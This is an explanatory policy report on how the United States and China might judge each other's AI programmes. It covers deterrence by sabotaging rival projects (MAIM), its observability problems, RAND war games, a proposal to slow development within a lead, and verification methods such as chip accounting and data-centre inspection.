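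Before the talks began, American agencies wrote in both 2025 and 2026 that China's leaders would try to reduce tension with Washington when this helped Beijing, protected its core interests and would "buy time" to strengthen its position. That may be true, but an analyst who relies on it can fit almost any Chinese behaviour to the same intention, by treating confrontation as rivalry and talks as a way to delay. Chinese analysts who already believe that the United States wants to contain China can interpret American offers to talk in the same way.

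## Studies of what happens when states act on a rival's programme

Several researchers have studied what might happen if a government acted on its estimate of a rival's AI programme before it could be sure the estimate was right. The most debated proposal is for states to threaten each other's projects.

### Deterrence by disabling AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would disable the project rather than wait to find out how the rival used it. If both sides expect this, neither should try to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still strike back.

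Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states could act against a rival's programme by means ranging from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that states would also have to limit AI development at home. Because MAIM would slow both sides, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count it as racing.

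The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on what each side has to know before it acts. A state retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack, which Wildeford calls a clear red line in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Under MAIM, a government acts before any harm occurs, based on a forecast of what a rival's project will produce.

To make that forecast, the government has to judge how close the project is to superintelligence, which depends partly on the definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, means AI that exceeds people in every strategically important domain, and AI might reach that point sooner. The government must also judge what the project is for. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, and want states to find ways to distinguish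 destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody disables a data centre that only runs consumer services.

How sure the government needs to be before attacking depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If it attacks a harmless project, it invites retaliation and may convince a hesitant rival that it needs a secret programme. If it misses a dangerous project, the rival may gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. If F is the harm from attacking a harmless project and M is the extra harm from leaving a dangerous one alone, attacking looks better once the probability of danger exceeds F ÷ (F + M).

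If attacking a harmless programme and missing a dangerous one would be equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a dangerous one would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. The invented analyst, who gave a crash programme a probability of 0.2 at the start, would then have recommended an attack before looking at any data centres. A government that is more afraid of losing needs less evidence to attack, so exaggerating what superintelligence would do for its owner could be as dangerous as misjudging the rival.

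Even good monitoring would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose one of 50 large AI projects is dangerous, and an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones. It should expect 0.9 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

### Whether a rival's progress can be observed

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, casts doubt on whether the United States and China could watch each other well enough to make MAIM work. In its example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes this for a superintelligence project and prepares to sabotage it, but China is only building a nationwide cloud service. China has since begun linking its computing centres into a national network, so the example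 is now plausible. In its example of a missed project, American agencies fail to notice a powerful new model design.

The commentary gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. One is that governments would mostly watch chips, data centres and computing power, although better algorithms or more efficient learning from data could matter just as much. Another is that progress might come too fast. In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a fast takeoff, AI would reach superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A government that feared this might attack early because it expected no second chance, which would give its rival a reason to attack even earlier.

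The third reason is that many companies do the work, often at several sites. According to AI Frontiers, at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and Chinese intelligence has the easier job because security at these laboratories is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own people more freely. Washington can at least examine the models that Chinese companies publish. Finally, spying may itself raise tensions, because an agent who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal its methods too. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

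Of the four, the fast takeoff is the most speculative, since nobody has seen one. The reliance on chips and buildings is already a problem. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. But these objections are mostly about how close a rival is, and answering them all would not show what its government intended.

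Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated part of this. They think espionage and sabotage against a large AI project would be relatively easy, and they suggest watching its scientists as well as its equipment. They expect AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, when development may need less computing power or fewer central sites. AI Frontiers objects that such verification does not exist yet and might arrive too late.

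In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to MAIM's critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that stabilising measures could make the threats less dangerous. This is a fair answer to critics who think rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not show that a government could tell which project to threaten.

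Deterrence can work without perfect observation, though. A state that thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being caught may decide not to start a secret project. But when observation is imperfect, a rival may still attack a state that has no such project because it wrongly believes that one exists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

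### What leaders believe about AGI

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about where the danger lies. RAND, an American policy research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume's five papers.

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She therefore thinks a faster, more open race might be safer, because governments would come to share expectations about the technology and its risks. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competing companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

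Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. A government in a close race has strong reasons to hide its progress, so going faster could shorten the period of uncertainty but make rivals less certain during it. Her view also conflicts with the race model in which teams took more risks once they knew each other's capability. However, that model assumed that every team was racing, and Kreps is also concerned with doubt about whether rivals are racing at all.

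James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike or build a perfect defence against its missiles. No one could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, failing to detect a rival's project would be much less dangerous than MAIM's supporters fear, and a government should demand much better evidence before attacking.

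Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a president who wrongly thought a rival was about to gain the power to disarm him might still attack. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about crises, in which unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to use their own weapons. An assessor in Washington therefore has to estimate what Beijing thinks American laboratories are about to achieve, as well as what Chinese laboratories can do.

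Mueller lists three ways a state can avert an attack on its AGI project: protect it, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something, such as more openness or shared technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection can include hiding facilities, which would make an innocent project look like a secret crash programme, so protection and threats could worsen the uncertainty that leads to attacks.

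### What a state needs to know as AGI gets closer

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the future competition between the United States and China into four phases. The table gives example questions for each phase, which are not CNAS's own.

| Phase | About the rival's capability | About its intention |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | How far ahead or behind is it, and what limits it? | Has the government decided to build AGI, or only its companies? |
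| One state is on the cusp of AGI | How many months remain, and could the last step fail? | What would the leader do with AGI, and would the other state attack first? |
| One state has AGI and the other does not | What can the system do reliably and cheaply, and how soon could others copy it? | Will the leader press its advantage, and will the other state wait? |
| Both states have AGI | Are the two systems comparable, and can each state control its own? | Would either government accept limits on their use? |

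In the first phase, a mistake about intention could start a race that neither government wanted. By the second phase, a rival's original reasons for building AGI matter less than its plans for using it, and assessing the state that is behind becomes as important as assessing the one that is ahead. Both governments would have little time to make these assessments, and the leaders they are assessing might not have decided what to do.

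CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A government might then think it was in the first phase while its rival thought the third had begun. CNAS also holds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost. A government that knew a rival had trained such a system would therefore know less about whether the rival would become dominant than MAIM assumes.

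CNAS finds a messy mixture of motives when it considers whether China is pursuing AGI now. It thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. It advises Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and to open diplomatic channels with Beijing. It also advises preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. A Chinese analyst who read that advice would have good reason to recommend more secrecy.

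### War games and strategies for uncertainty

CNAS wants Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. RAND already runs exercises on related crises, in which participants play members of the Principals Committee, the senior National Security Council group that recommends a response to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Girven writes in a RAND newsletter that RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. They took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to roughly 13 players a session.

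*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn of intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

Players in the scenario knew that China's leaders had made a decision, which is the fact real analysts find hardest to establish. The players still had to judge whether the programme's timetable was technically believable and whether the American company's claim was true. They stressed that the government needed to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and wanted it to be able to work out quickly whether the first state to build AGI would keep its advantage.

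The players' advice varied with their beliefs about AGI. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. All the players had the same information about China's decision, so better intelligence on it would not have settled their disagreement.

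These games show what could happen, not how likely it is. If four of the six groups had recommended sabotage, that would not mean a real government had a two-in-three chance of doing so. RAND wrote the crisis and chose the players, who had two hours and did not have to live with the results. A real report about China would also prompt arguments over its source. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, and the games seem well suited to that because they can reveal, for example, that none of the players knows how to check a company's claim to have built AGI.

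In 2026 RAND also published strategies for governments that do not know what kind of AI future to expect. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises one called Freedom of Action, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. RAND compares seven broad strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global halt, and deterrence in which the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents foreign programmes, by force if necessary. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles another of the seven, acceleration.

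RAND identifies five uncertainties that should guide the choice: how near the danger is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether states can restrain themselves together, whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone could suppress other states' programmes. The rival's intention matters mainly to the question of joint restraint. For example, a joint project would be hopeless with a partner determined to win alone, but research on AI safety would be useful whatever China had decided. RAND also wants Washington to develop ways to observe foreign computing power and verify future agreements, so that it can make a better-informed choice later.

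In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies even less on assessing the rival. The United States would make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. These precautions make sense whether the rival has already decided to pursue AGI or might decide to later, and they threaten it less than plans to attack its data centres would. They would probably be inadequate if the first AGI gave its owner overwhelming power.

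### Slowing down only within a lead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies slow AI development, but by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. Otherwise, he argued in a passage Qian quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

Under this rule, if American companies led by seven months, the average gap on Epoch AI's index, they could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before Chinese companies drew level. The gap on that index has varied from 4 to 14 months, so the rule would allow 8 to 28 months at half speed, depending on which figure Washington believed.

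Amodei sets the pace by capability and takes China's intention as given, as the word "unpaced" implies. There is a good case for this. Outsiders can measure Chinese models much better than they can judge what Chinese leaders intend, and those leaders might change their plans anyway. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, wrongly counting on Chinese restraint might be an irreversible mistake. The rule also doesn't have to assume that Xi Jinping has decided to build AGI, because Chinese companies could overtake a paused American industry just by continuing to improve their products.

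One objection to Amodei's limit is that it assumes Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. They learn so much from American models that their progress would probably slow too if American companies stopped releasing better ones, in which case the limit would allow too short a pause. Beijing might also choose to slow down if Washington did. The limit does not account for that response, although a slowdown within the lead would test for it without giving up much.

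The rule also gives no way to judge whether the available time is enough. If making a system safe takes 18 months and the lead is seven months, a government that followed the rule would have to go ahead 11 months too soon. It would do so to avoid losing first place, yet CNAS doubts that being first would automatically bring dominance. To decide whether second place is worse than an unsafe system, the government would have to judge what the rival intends to do with its lead.

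Amodei would keep the lead over China as large as possible to give democracies more room to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She sees the problem as more psychological than technical, because people who fear losing to China will always find another reason to get further ahead first. One way to widen the lead is to let AI speed up American AI research, but controlling that acceleration is much of the purpose of a slowdown. Export controls are another way, but Beijing already sees them as containment.

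If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about MAIM, a larger lead would also be more dangerous, because a rival might see the lead that Amodei treats as time for safety work as a reason for sabotage. Amodei's rule is reasonable as a limit on what the United States should do alone while it knows little about China's plans. It would be a poor permanent policy, because Washington could go on assuming the worst about Beijing without ever having to check.

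### Verification in place of judging intention

Two governments that cannot read each other's intentions could still agree on limits and check whether each side keeps them. Suppose they banned training runs above a certain size unless both had approved them. An inspector would then need to find out whether China had exceeded the limit, but not whether its leaders wanted AGI.

Inspectors could use several methods together.

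| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting, from factory to data centre | How many advanced chips a state has, where they are and who controls them | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and better algorithms that need fewer of them |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether a site is training one very large model or serving many customers | Secret sites, training spread over many small ones, and changes after the visit |
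| Evaluators inside laboratories | What a model can do, and how far it is automating AI research | Models that the laboratory hides, and plans made in a ministry |

Chip accounting resembles the way nuclear inspectors track uranium, but even small errors could hide many chips. An error of 5 per cent in the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's present stock would leave the equivalent of 230,000 H100s unaccounted for, enough for two clusters of 100,000 each. A forbidden training run could also begin and end between inspections if it took four months and inspectors came every six.

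Outside evaluation of AI companies has made some progress in the United States. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators and OpenAI has pledged to match it. These are promises by companies, and Beijing would learn little from evaluators it did not trust. Beijing would find Chinese evaluators in American laboratories more convincing, but they might take the laboratories' methods back to China.

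Like Katzke and Futerman, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think inspecting AI in general would expose too many other secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets and sell to governments at higher prices.

Such a cartel would help an observer tell whether an AI system belonged to an army. It would help an assessor of AGI programmes less, because a commercial laboratory could build AGI while obeying every rule about military systems. A limit on the largest training runs would address that problem better, and as Katzke and Futerman argue, those runs should be the easiest to find under present methods.

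A government's willingness to accept inspection would also be evidence about its intention. In an invented example, a state sprinting for AGI has a 10% chance of accepting thorough inspections, and a state with other plans has a 50% chance. An analyst who starts out thinking a sprint is 20% likely should lower that to about 5% if the state accepts and raise it only to about 31% if it refuses, because many governments would refuse just to protect ordinary secrets.

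Verification would not show what a state planned to do after leaving the agreement. A state could obey the limit for years while it collected chips, trained engineers and improved its algorithms, much as a state can stay able to build a nuclear weapon quickly without building one. Negotiators would therefore have to limit how quickly a state could go from compliance to a finished system, so that inspectors had time to notice and other governments time to respond.
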